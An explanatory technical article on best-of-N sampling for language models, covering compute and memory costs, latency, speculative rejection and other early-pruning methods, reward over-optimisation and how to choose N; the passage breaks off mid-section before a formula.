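# Best-of-N sampling in practice: compute cost, speculative rejection and software

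## What does best-of-N sampling cost as N grows?

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. It draws N independent responses to one prompt, scores each and returns the one with the highest score. The responses vary in quality because the model generates text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution.

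The scores come from a reward model. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe reward models as learned functions that predict a single number, meant to reflect human preferences or some task-specific standard of quality. An ordinary reward model rates a response as a whole; a process reward model rates the intermediate steps of a solution. Write x for the prompt, y₁ to y_N for the responses and s for the reward model. Best-of-N sampling then returns

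$$y^* = \underset{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}}{\arg\max}\; s(x, y),$$

that is, whichever response has the largest score.

In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who asks for the best way to hack into someone's bank account. One response opens with a warning never to do this and scores 8.19. Another begins to explain how hackers usually start and scores −0.50. If N is 2 and these are the responses, the user sees the warning. Only the order of the scores matters, and the numbers have no meaning outside this prompt.

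Sun and colleagues put practical values of N between 4 and 128, though some research has gone as high as 60,000. Each further response adds less expected reward than the one before it, so the resources needed for a large N matter a good deal. These include arithmetic, memory on the GPU (the processor that runs the model), latency (the time between sending a prompt and receiving the chosen response) and money. These four grow at very different rates, and a method that saves one of them may save little of another.

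### Arithmetic

A model performs about two operations per parameter for every token it processes, one multiplication and one addition. (Parameters are the numbers learned in training.) For example, a generator might have 8 billion parameters and a reward model 7 billion, with a prompt of 200 tokens, responses of 500 tokens and N = 64. The generator then performs 16 billion operations per token, or 8 trillion per response. The reward model performs 14 billion per token and processes both the prompt and the response, 700 tokens in all, for a total of 9.8 trillion per response.

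| Operations, in trillions | One response, no scoring | 64 responses, scored |
|---|---|---|
| Processing the prompt | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Generating | 8.0 | 512.0 |
| Scoring | 0 | 627.2 |
| Total | 11.2 | 1,142.4 |

The total is about 102 times that of a single unscored response. It exceeds 64 times because scoring accounts for 55% of the operations.

The 200-token prompt appears only once in the right-hand column because all 64 responses share it. The generator's intermediate results for the prompt do not depend on the tokens that follow, so it can compute them once and reuse them for every response. Without this reuse, the total would be 1,344 trillion operations, or 120 times the total for a single response.

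The rule of two operations per parameter leaves out attention, the mechanism by which each new token draws on all earlier ones. This matters little for short responses. In an 8-billion-parameter model of the Llama 3 design (Meta's open models), attention adds about 1.5% to the computation needed to generate 500 tokens. For a reasoning trace of 30,000 tokens, it adds about 50%, because later tokens have many more earlier tokens to draw on.

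### Why scoring takes less time than its arithmetic suggests

The model generates tokens one at a time because it cannot compute token 301 before it has chosen token 300. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with prompt processing, where all tokens are known in advance and the GPU can work on them in parallel. During generation, the GPU must fetch the model's weights from memory at every step but does little arithmetic with them, so most of its computing power sits idle while the data arrive.

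*EdgeReasoning* (Kubwimana and Huang, 2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a small module for robots and similar machines. At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights take up 16 GB. The module's memory delivers 204.8 GB per second, so reading the weights once takes 78 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token would take about 3 milliseconds, even on the chip's ordinary cores. The measured time per token was between 92 and 100 milliseconds, and memory reads account for most of it. Over a whole benchmark, the model generated 2.4 times as many tokens as it received in prompts, and generating them took 192 times as long as processing the prompts.

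Server hardware is faster, but generating a response still takes much longer than processing the prompt. *HARISSA* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A40 takes 87 milliseconds to process an entire prompt, then 28 milliseconds to generate each token. At that rate, a 500-token response takes 14 seconds.

Scoring a response is similar to processing a prompt. The text already exists, so the reward model can process all its tokens in a single pass. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason scoring is considerably faster than generating. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026), generating 92,160 solutions to maths problems took an estimated 48 to 60 GPU-hours, and scoring them with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model took 4 to 6. Scoring therefore took about a tenth as long as generation, although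 a count of operations might suggest they would take about the same time.

Scoring can take longer than generation when responses are short. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, timed both stages for 64 responses on one Nvidia RTX A6000. Reward models of about 8 billion parameters took 2.4 seconds on average to score the set. Generating it took about 11 seconds for long answers but only 0.65 seconds for headlines, titles and tweets, so scoring took more than three times as long as generation for the short responses. The gap is partly an artefact of running the reward models on slower software than the generator. It also arises because the reward model processed the full prompt again with every response, and a headline is very short next to its prompt.

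A smaller reward model scores responses faster, though by less than its size would suggest. In *Pause and Reflect* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter reward model took about half as long as an 8-billion-parameter one from the same family. The advantage of scoring in a single pass disappears if the scorer is a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, because judging then requires generating text too. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) allowed such judges up to 32,000 tokens per call.

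### GPU memory

As it generates text, a model stores the intermediate values (called keys and values) it has computed for all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them at every step. This store, the KV cache, grows with every token of every response in progress.

The size of the key-value cache depends on the model's design. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads. The model's dimension of 4,096 is split over 32 attention heads, which gives 128 numbers per head. Each token therefore needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers, where the 2 accounts for keys and values. At two bytes per number, that is 128 KiB per token.

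For 64 responses of 500 tokens, the cache takes about 4 GB, which is small compared with the 16 GB of weights. The prompt adds 26 MB if the responses share one copy and 1.7 GB if each has its own. For a reasoning model of the same design that writes 64 traces of 30,000 tokens, the cache takes about 250 GB. An 80 GB GPU has room for the weights and roughly 16 such traces, before allowing for working memory. If a 7-billion-parameter reward model occupies 14 GB of the same GPU, the number of traces falls to 12.

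Using a smaller generator reduces resource use by less than its parameter count would suggest. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, report that Qwen3-0.6B, whose weights take up 1.2 GB, needs 3.5 GB of cache for 32,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B, with about fifty times as many parameters, needs 8 GB. They argue that earlier comparisons overstated the efficiency of small models that draw many samples, because they counted only operations. When they also accounted for reading the cache, a 14-billion-parameter model with fewer attempts was more efficient. Their experiments assumed a perfect selector, so the finding applies to generating samples and not to reward models.

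Memory also differs from the other resources in that it limits how many responses can be generated at once. An additional response uses otherwise empty memory until that limit is reached, after which the user needs another GPU or has to generate the responses in several rounds.

### Latency

Sun and colleagues describe the latency of best-of-N sampling as "largely unaffected by N", since the GPU can generate and score the responses in parallel. This is a fair approximation for short responses on a machine with spare capacity. At each step the GPU reads the weights once for all N responses, but it also reads each response's cache. In the worked example, the 64 responses have 250 tokens each at the halfway point, and their caches take up about 2.1 GB. Reading them along with the 16 GB of weights adds 13% to the step's memory traffic. With 30,000-token responses, the caches take up 126 GB at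 the halfway point, eight times as much as the weights, and each step becomes much slower.

Measured latency rises with N, but far more slowly than N itself. Kubwimana and Huang found that it roughly doubled between 1 and 64 parallel samples of 128 tokens. In *StarOR* (2026), where a model writes optimisation programs, going from 2 samples to 32 raised the token count 16-fold, from 8,600 to 141,800, but the waiting time only 2.8-fold, from 37 to 104 seconds. That time includes running the programs, because their results, rather than a reward model, determined which sample was chosen.

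Besides slowing each step, drawing more responses is likely to make the longest one longer, and a batch isn't complete until its longest response is. For example, during the reinforcement training of one model in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), responses averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the clock time.

Latency also depends on server load. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) point out in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* that other people's requests slow down each step and, once the server is full, force new responses to wait. If the server cannot hold all N responses at once, latency rises from the time of the longest response towards the sum of all their times. When vLLM, the serving system of Kwon and colleagues, runs short of memory, it suspends the most recent requests, and it suspends all the responses to one prompt together. It either copies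 their caches to main memory or discards them and recomputes them later. A large N can therefore add almost no latency on a quiet server but a lot on a busy one, even with the same model and GPU.

Token counts don't capture any of this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, compared one long chain of reasoning with a majority vote over several shorter ones. The single chain used tokens more efficiently, but the parallel samples could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster. Latency, in turn, doesn't account for the amount of hardware used. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found that spreading a batch of the same size over more GPUs usually reduced latency but nearly always increased energy use.

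### Money and energy

A customer who buys tokens from a provider pays for the output of all N responses, however efficiently the provider's GPUs generate them. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware pays for GPU time and electricity, which grow much more slowly with N.

In *Sample Count Is Not Enough*, Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026) measured the difference on grade-school maths problems, running Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on a dedicated Nvidia A100. They chose the answers by majority vote, so the figures exclude scoring.

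| | N = 1 | N = 8, one batch |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per prompt | 596 J | 975 J |
| Mean latency | 5.26 s | 7.64 s |
| GPU-hours per 1,000 prompts | 1.46 | 2.12 |

Generating eight responses instead of one took 45% more GPU time and 64% more energy. At a fixed price per token, the output would have cost about eight times as much. The comparison favours the owner of an idle GPU, because on a full server the seven extra responses would have displaced other customers' work, which a provider has to charge for.

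The saving also depends on running the responses together. When Kashaniyan and Jannesari generated the same number of responses in eight consecutive calls instead of a single batch, energy use rose to 4.9 times as much and 95th-percentile latency to 6.1 times as much. For a second model, Phi-3-mini, average power fell from 178 to 140 watts in the serial runs, but total energy use still rose because the GPU ran for six times as long. They recommend putting as many responses into each call as memory allows. They tested two small models with Hugging Face's generation software, and the ratios may well differ for larger models or for systems that mix many users' requests.

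Kubwimana and Huang report the same effect in dollars. On their Orin module, running a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a maths benchmark cost $0.302 per million tokens when it processed one sequence at a time and $0.027 in batches of 30. Both figures include electricity and hardware wear.

A user who wants to limit more than one of these quantities has to decide how much weight to give each. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2025) subtracts two penalties from expected accuracy, one per token generated and one per second of waiting, at rates the user sets. The penalty for waiting could be close to zero for a job that runs overnight, but may outweigh the token penalty for a chatbot.

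## How do speculative rejection and related methods stop weak responses early?

Best-of-N sampling generates N responses and discards all but one. Speculative rejection, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces the compute used on the discarded responses by scoring responses before they are finished and stopping those that look weak.

Speculative rejection reduces the number of responses in progress. Despite the similar name, it has little to do with speculative decoding (also called speculative sampling), which speeds up a single response. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* that speculative decoding uses a small draft model to propose several tokens, which the large model then checks in parallel. The rule for accepting tokens ensures that the text follows the same probability distribution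 as the large model's own output. A system can use both methods, but both draw on the arithmetic capacity that generation leaves idle, so the gains may not multiply.

### Partial rewards

A partial reward is the reward model's score for an unfinished response. In the bank-account example, the warning had a partial reward of 2.92 and the explanation of how hackers start had −1.88, so the two responses ranked in the same order early on as they did at the end. Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 responses with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored each one at 256 tokens and again when it was finished. Responses with higher partial rewards tended to get higher final rewards. The eventual winner had a partial reward of 2.92, and stopping every response below that score would have saved 85.5% of the tokens without losing the winner.

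That figure is a best case, because nobody knows the best response's partial reward until that response is finished, and scores vary widely between prompts. Speculative rejection therefore drops a fixed fraction of responses instead of every response below a fixed score.

### The algorithm

1. Start many more responses than the GPU could hold if they all ran to the end.
2. Generate them in parallel until the KV cache has nearly filled the memory.
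3. Score every response as it stands.
4. Drop the fraction α with the lowest scores (α is the rejection rate), which frees memory.
5. Continue with the rest, repeating steps 2 to 4 whenever memory runs short, and return the finished response with the highest reward.

For example, suppose the GPU can hold the caches of 400,000 tokens, every response would be 800 tokens long if completed, and α is 0.5. The method starts 2,000 responses.

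| Stage | Responses in progress | Tokens generated | Tokens in memory at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to token 200 | 2,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Tokens 201 to 400 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Tokens 401 to 800 | 500 | 200,000 | 400,000 |

The checks happen at 200 and 400 tokens, and 500 responses finish. Best-of-2000 would generate 1.6 million tokens and hold all of them in memory at its peak. Speculative rejection generates half as many, 800,000, and its peak memory use is a quarter as large.

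Speculative rejection barely reduces the compute needed for scoring, though. With a 200-token prompt, a reward model that starts from scratch at every check processes 1.9 million tokens, compared with 2 million for scoring 2,000 finished responses once. Someone with a single GPU might also prefer to compare the method with best-of-500, the largest ordinary run that fits in the same memory. Speculative rejection generates twice as many tokens as best-of-500 over the same number of steps, but it can choose among 2,000 response openings instead of 500.

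Sun and colleagues found that a lower rejection rate (α) gave higher final rewards but took slightly longer, because more responses stay in progress and the reward model runs more often.

### One GPU against 16 to 32

Sun and colleagues tested speculative rejection on 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of user instructions, using Nvidia H100 GPUs. Their implementation of ordinary best-of-N could fit 120 responses on one GPU. They doubled N repeatedly from 120 to 3,840, which corresponds to 32 GPUs, but used at most eight GPUs at once and repeated runs to reach larger N. With Llama-3-8B as the generator and RM-Mistral-7B as the reward model, speculative rejection on one GPU reached a reward that best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match, at similar latency.

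They also had GPT-4-Turbo compare the responses with those from best-of-120. These runs used another reward model, ArmoRM-Llama-3-8B, and an α of 0.5. The win rates below include a correction for length.

| Generator | Best-of-3840 | Speculative rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77.21% | 73.31% |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.91% | 77.91% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.01% | 58.80% |

Speculative rejection did better on two models and worse on Mistral-7B. The paper gives no error bars, but a win rate over 100 prompts has a standard error of roughly four to five points, so only the 20-point lead on Llama-3-8B is clearly more than chance. That lead is hard to explain, because speculative rejection imitates best-of-N with a large N and should score about as well, yet best-of-N never got above 61.05% on this model at any N tested. Part of the reason may be that the two methods used different programs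 to generate text.

The range of 16 to 32 GPUs probably overstates the saving over a well-built baseline. Sun and colleagues wrote an efficient inference system for their own method but ran best-of-N on the standard generate() function of Hugging Face's Transformers library. A system such as vLLM, which allocates memory as it generates tokens, could probably fit more than 120 ordinary responses on an H100, so best-of-N would need fewer GPUs. In a further experiment, they scored responses by the generator's own average log-probability instead of a reward model. The speed-up over best-of-3840 was 77 times for Mistral-7B, 31 times for Llama-3-8B and 12 times for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and they attribute part of the Mistral figure to an inefficiency in Hugging Face's code.

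The reward also rose less for the instruction-tuned model, the kind that most chatbots use. Its responses are shorter, so fewer checks happen before they end. If memory never fills, no checks happen and the method is the same as best-of-N with a large batch.

Reward models are also usually trained on finished text, so their scores for unfinished responses can be misleading. Sun and colleagues suggest training them to predict the expected final score from a partial response, and adapting α to the prompt, since early scores are likely to be more informative for some prompts than for others.

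### Other signals and other moments to prune

Later methods change what is scored, when pruning happens, or both. Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, 2025) use a process reward model partway through each step of a solution. ST-BoN (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, 2025) and STEP (Liang, Huang and colleagues, *Hidden States as Early Signals*, 2026) use the generator's hidden states, the vectors its layers compute for each token.

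| Method | What it scores | When it prunes |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative rejection | The unfinished response, with a reward model | Whenever memory is nearly full |
| Early rejection in beam search | The unfinished step, with a process reward model | After 32, 64 or 128 tokens of every step |
| ST-BoN | Agreement between the responses' hidden states | Once, 20 tokens after the responses have all diverged |
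| STEP | Hidden states at the end of each step, with a small trained network | Whenever memory is full, one response at a time |

### How far to trust an early score

Beam search builds several solutions in parallel, one reasoning step at a time. After each step, a process reward model scores the candidates, and the search keeps the best and branches each into several continuations. Cheshmi and colleagues instead score candidates partway through each step and complete only the promising ones. They report that this reduces operations by a factor of 1.4 to 9 with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Their detailed results range more widely, from a factor of 1.07 for Llama-3.2-3B with 64 candidates on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, to 14 for Qwen2.5-3B with 8 candidates on SAT questions.

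They use a simple model to show how an early score can predict a later one. Suppose a score is a running total to which every token adds an independent random amount with variance v. After τ of the step's L tokens, the partial total has variance τv and the final total will have variance Lv. The two totals share only their first τ terms, so their covariance is τv, and their correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\tau v}{\sqrt{\tau v \cdot L v}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau}{L}}.$$

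A check a quarter of the way through a step therefore gives a correlation of 0.5, and a correlation of 0.8 requires 64% of the tokens. Process reward models don't add up token scores, but the formula is roughly right. It predicts a correlation of 0.71 halfway through a step. Cheshmi and colleagues found that the halfway scores of two reward models explained 63% and 72% of the variance in their final scores, which corresponds to correlations of 0.79 and 0.85.

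These steps are short, and if the formula also held for whole reasoning traces, the score at token 2,048 of a 20,000-token trace would have a correlation of only 0.32 with the final score.

Cheshmi and colleagues also derive a limit on the risk of dropping the candidate that would have ended up best:

$$\Pr(\text{best candidate dropped}) \le (N-1)\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{4\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here Δ is the smallest gap in expected partial score between the best candidate and any other, and σ measures the noise. They describe this risk as falling exponentially with the length of the prefix, but the formula does not include the length, so a longer prefix lowers the bound only if it widens the gap or reduces the noise. With 64 candidates, the bound falls below 5% only if the best candidate leads its closest rival by more than five times σ. Such a large lead seems unlikely among 64 attempts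 at the same step.

The accuracy results are also mixed, although the paper says the savings come without any loss. Qwen2.5-3B became more accurate on both MATH-500 and the SAT questions when the check came after 64 or 128 tokens. Llama-3.2-3B often became less accurate. On the SAT questions with four candidates, a check at 32 tokens lowered its accuracy from 37.1% to 30.8%, and a check at 128 tokens lowered it to 34.6%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model, a check at 128 tokens lowered its accuracy from 40.4% to 32.2%.

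### Agreement instead of a reward model

ST-BoN generates N responses until no two are identical, then continues for 20 more tokens. At each of these tokens, it reduces the layer-to-layer changes in each response's hidden states to a single number and picks the response whose number is closest to the others'. It then completes the response it picked most often and stops the rest. Like majority voting, the method assumes that a line of reasoning that resembles the others is more likely to be right.

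Wang and colleagues report that ST-BoN used over 90% less memory than full best-of-N, not counting the model's weights, and took about half as long. They calculated the memory saving from average response lengths, without counting the 20-token window. In one of their examples, the responses have all diverged by token 18 and the chosen one ends at token 359. For a large N, their formula would give a saving of 95% for this example, or 89% with the window included. For short responses, the cache is small compared with the weights, so the time saved matters more than the memory.

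ST-BoN was slightly less accurate than full best-of-N on competition maths, especially when best-of-N used a reward model trained for maths. It did about as well or better on three other reasoning benchmarks when N was at least 10, and GPT-4-Turbo rated ST-BoN's answers to AlpacaFarm prompts as better. However, ST-BoN favours the most typical response, which helps little if most responses share the same mistake. It also needs access to hidden states, which providers of closed models generally don't offer.

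### Waiting for memory on long traces

When long reasoning traces fill the GPU's memory, vLLM suspends some of them until others finish. Liang and colleagues found that this waiting accounted for about 40% of the latency on one competition problem. STEP avoids the wait by removing a trace whenever memory fills.

STEP chooses which trace to remove with a two-layer network that uses the hidden state at the end of each reasoning step to estimate the chance that the trace is correct. Liang and colleagues trained it on 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect traces for each generator, labelling every step with the outcome of its whole trace. STEP averages the estimates over the steps so far and drops the trace with the lowest average. It then chooses the answer by a vote among the remaining traces, weighted by their scores.

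Liang and colleagues built STEP into a modified version of vLLM and compared it with majority voting over 64 traces. They report 45% to 70% lower latency on average, with higher accuracy. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on a maths competition, majority voting spent 1,526 seconds waiting and 1,256 generating, while STEP spent none waiting and 1,024 generating. Eliminating the wait accounts for 87% of the time saved.

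Generating fewer tokens does not guarantee a shorter wait. DeepConf stops traces when the generator's token probabilities indicate low confidence. With the same model on AIME 2025, another maths competition, it used 916,000 tokens per problem and took 1,475 seconds, while STEP used 990,000 tokens but took only 891 seconds. STEP saves much less time when memory is not under pressure. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it cut latency by more than half on competition maths but by only 8% to 12% on three benchmarks with shorter traces.

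The 45% to 70% figure does not apply directly to best-of-N sampling, because it comes from majority voting, which uses no reward model and works only for answers that a program can compare and count. But best-of-N responses would also have to queue on an overfull GPU, so much of the saving in waiting time would probably remain.

### Comparisons on the same tasks

Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, compared four kinds of pruning signal on long reasoning traces under the same conditions. Each model started 64 traces per problem, and after 2,048 tokens each signal selected 8 to continue. They measured the average accuracy of those 8 traces. Random pruning would, on average, give the same accuracy as all 64 traces, so a signal is useful only if it beats that figure.

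| Model and competition | All 64 traces | Text similarity | External judge | Token confidence | STOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 30.1% | 26.3% | 32.5% | 32.9% | 37.9% |
| 8B, AIME 2025 | 70.7% | 69.2% | 72.5% | 70.4% | 72.9% |
| 20B, HMMT 2025 | 48.1% | 45.8% | 45.4% | 46.3% | 52.9% |

The external judge is a separately trained model that evaluates the text, so it is the most similar of the four to the reward model in speculative rejection. It scored lower than no pruning in 8 of 16 combinations of model and maths competition, though often by less than a point. It also saved fewer tokens than STOP on these competitions (48% to 73%, compared with 68% to 81%).

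Bi and colleagues' own method, STOP, is a small trained add-on that uses the generator's cache to predict whether a trace will succeed. It had the highest accuracy in all 20 of their comparisons, which also included a science benchmark. Like STEP, it needs training data from traces with known outcomes. The results suggest that a reward model is poor at choosing which long traces to stop at 2,048 tokens, but they don't show how well a reward model would do with later or repeated checks.

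Speculative rejection also cannot recover a response it has dropped, even if only the last few sentences were bad. *Selective Regenerative Decoding* (Pu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by sorting candidates into three groups by reward. It keeps the best and discards the worst. For those in between, it finds the first point where the score falls, keeps the text before it and regenerates the rest. In tests on maths, science, question answering and general instructions, the method matched the accuracy of best-of-N with far fewer generated tokens, and did better than speculative rejection when the token budget was small.

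Those comparisons count only generated tokens, not the compute used for scoring, which grows when a method scores the same text repeatedly. On MATH-500 with 100 candidates, Pu and colleagues' method spent 16.1 seconds per problem generating text and 13.5 seconds scoring it. With 10 candidates, scoring took 1.3 of 7.2 seconds.

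## How large should N be, and should it differ between prompts?

Stopping weak responses early reduces the compute a large N requires, but practitioners still have to decide how many responses to start. Raw scores can't be compared between prompts, so reward rank is a more convenient measure. It is the share of the model's possible responses to the same prompt that would score lower. A response with a reward rank of 0.9 outscores 90% of what the model would write.

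### Diminishing returns

Suppose a user has N responses and draws one more. If there are no ties, each of the N + 1 responses is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one wins with probability 1/(N + 1). The best of the original N outscores the new response the rest of the time, so its expected reward rank is

$$1 - \frac{1}{N+1} = \frac{N}{N+1}.$$

Going from N to N + 1 responses therefore raises the expected rank by

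$$\frac{N+1}{N+2} - \frac{N}{N+1} = \frac{1}{(N+1)(N+2)}.$$

| N | Expected reward rank | Gain from one more response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.0333 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.0033 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 0.00023 |
| 128 | 0.992 | 0.00006 |

The formula holds for every prompt, generator and reward model, as long as ties are rare. It does not apply to pass/fail rewards, where most responses tie. Jacobson and colleagues compared the formula with pools of 960 scored responses per prompt. Low-precision storage had left many scores tied, but for N of 80 or more the measured rank was never more than about 0.001 below the formula's value.

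To choose N, a user has to decide the smallest gain in expected rank that justifies drawing another response. If that minimum is 0.001, the 31st response is worth drawing because it adds 0.00101, but the 32nd is not because it adds only 0.00095. The best fixed N is therefore 31, with an expected rank of 0.969. Because the gain shrinks with the square of N, lowering the minimum to a quarter of that value only doubles the best N, to 62.

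Sun and colleagues give a practical range of 4 to 128 for N, which corresponds to expected ranks of 0.80 to 0.99. Recent experiments use similar values. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, go up to 32, and Jacobson and colleagues report their main savings against best-of-40. These values come from research, and companies may well use others in their products.

The expected reward rank of the best of N responses is N/(N + 1) for both easy and hard prompts, but how much a higher rank improves quality depends on the prompt. On an easy factual question, nearly every response may be correct, so moving from a rank of 0.5 to 0.99 changes little. On a problem the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, a response with a rank of 0.99 is probably still wrong.

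If each response is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of N is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N. On a prompt where p = 0.5, four responses give a 94% chance. On a prompt where p = 0.01, 64 responses give 47% and 128 give 72%. Best-of-N then returns a correct response only if the reward model scores one highest.

### When a larger N makes the answer worse

Reward over-optimisation occurs when selecting harder for the reward model's score stops improving true quality, or lowers it. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses how this limits N. A particular response has N chances to appear, so best-of-N sampling can make it at most N times as likely to reach the user. In the worst case, all of that extra probability goes to responses the reward model misjudges. If the reward model's mean squared error is ε² over the generator's ordinary responses,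 it can then be as high as Nε² over the returned responses, and the average error can be as high as ε√N.

Leaving out constant factors, their limit on how far best-of-N falls short of a high-quality comparison is

$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim \frac{A}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

A is smaller when the generator often produces good responses. The first term reflects the risk that none of the N responses is good, and the second reflects the risk of choosing a bad one that the reward model overrates. Their sum is smallest at

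$$N = \left(\frac{2A}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2/3}.$$

If the reward model's error falls to an eighth, the best N is about four times as large and the shortfall falls to about a quarter. Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases no choice of N does better than this. Nobody knows A and ε for a real prompt, so the formula explains why there is a best N but can't be used to calculate it.

The effect appeared on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with a single response from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The last column shows the results for InferenceTimePessimism, the paper's proposed remedy.

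| Reward model | Best-of-8192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3B | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, drawing 8,192 responses gave worse answers than drawing one.

InferenceTimePessimism picks a response at random, with probabilities that depend on the rewards. It first finds the cutoff that rewards exceed by β on average, where β is a chosen setting and a reward below the cutoff counts as an excess of zero. It is then designed to return each response with probability proportional to its excess. For example, if four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 4 and β is 1, the cutoff is 1.67 and the probabilities are 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. A response with a mistakenly high score is therefore more likely to be chosen, but not certain to be. A larger β makes selection more cautious,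 and because β is separate from N, drawing more responses does not make selection more extreme.

Huang and colleagues used the best β for each task but kept N at 8,192, which biases the comparison in favour of the remedy. A smaller N would probably have recovered much of the loss with the weak reward model. With the two stronger reward models, the remedy made no clear difference on these problems.

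An average can also hide failures on hard prompts. Rho and Lee had a 270-million-parameter model continue film reviews in a positive tone, and used a sentiment classifier as the true measure of quality. As N rose from 1 to 32, average quality improved, but the number of unacceptable responses that their reward model rated acceptable rose from 104 to 210. When a prompt has few good responses, most extra draws are bad, and drawing more of them makes it more likely that one gets a high score by mistake.

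### Choosing N from a pool of responses

A plot of reward against N always rises, so it cannot reveal over-optimisation. The following procedure uses a separate measure of quality.

1. Set aside at least 100 prompts that resemble real use and played no part in training the reward model.
2. Draw a pool of M responses to each, with M several times the largest N under consideration, and score them with the reward model.
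3. Judge the responses by something else, such as known answers, software tests or human ratings.
4. Calculate the expected quality of the winner for every N, and average over prompts.
5. Measure latency and cost at a few values of N, and choose the point beyond which the extra quality isn't worth the extra cost.

Step 4 needs no further generation. Huang and colleagues drew 20,000 responses per prompt and repeatedly took random subsets of them. Jacobson and colleagues give an exact formula for reward rank, which works equally well for any other measure of quality. Number the responses from lowest to highest reward and write q_k for the quality of the k-th. It wins a draw of N only if the draw includes it and takes the other N − 1 from the k − 1 responses below it, so the expected quality is

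$$Q(N) = \sum_{k=N}^{M} q_k\,\binom{k-1}{N-1}\Big/\binom{M}{N}.$$

For example, suppose a pool has five responses, ranked from lowest to highest reward, and only the third and fourth are correct. The response with the highest reward is therefore wrong. The expected accuracy is 40% for N = 1, 50% for N = 2, 40% for N = 3, 20% for N = 4 and zero for N = 5. The best choice is N = 2, although the expected reward keeps rising up to N = 5.

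The pool of M responses has to be much larger than N because the top response is selected in a fraction N/M of draws. With 960 responses and N = 320, a single response accounts for a third of the estimate for each prompt. If judging the whole pool is too expensive, raters can judge a random sample of the selected responses for each candidate N.

### Stopping when another response isn't worth its cost

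With a fixed N, sampling continues regardless of the rewards so far. If the third response is already excellent, generating the rest is probably a waste. Adaptive best-of-N means any rule that bases the number of responses on the prompt or on the rewards so far.

The standard rule comes from the Pandora's Box problem in economics. Someone can open boxes one at a time, pays a fee for each, and at the end keeps the best prize found. When the boxes are alike, the best strategy is to continue until a prize exceeds a fixed threshold, the value at which the expected improvement from one more box equals the fee. For a reward rank of u and a cost of c per response, the expected improvement is

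$$\int_u^1 (v-u)\,dv = \frac{(1-u)^2}{2},$$

so the threshold is 1 − √(2c). At a cost of 0.001 it is about 0.955. Each draw has a 4.5% chance of exceeding it, so the rule takes 22.4 draws on average.

| | Fixed N = 31 | Stop above 0.955 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of responses | 31 | 22.4 |
| Average reward rank | 0.969 | 0.978 |
| Rank minus cost | 0.938 | 0.955 |

The adaptive rule gets a higher rank with 28% fewer responses. Half of all runs stop within 16 draws, about a quarter need more than 31, and 1% need more than 100.

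This variation comes entirely from luck. Ranked rewards have the same distribution for every prompt, so the rule generates the same number of responses on average for easy and hard prompts. To treat them differently, it would have to account for how much better the next response might be, not just where it would rank.

By the argument of Huang and colleagues, the adaptive rule should also be less exposed to the reward model's mistakes than best-of-N, because it can't raise the probability of any one response as much. It returns a random response from the top 4.5%, so it makes any particular response at most 22.4 times as likely as in ordinary sampling. Best-of-N needs N = 44 for the same average rank, and can make a response up to 44 times as likely.

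### When the reward distribution is unknown

In practice, nobody knows a response's true reward rank when it arrives. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, estimate the upper end of the distribution from the rewards so far. After a minimum number of draws, their method takes the exponential of each reward and fits an exponential distribution to the values above the median. From this fit it estimates the 99th-percentile reward, κ, and converts any reward v into an acceptance rate:

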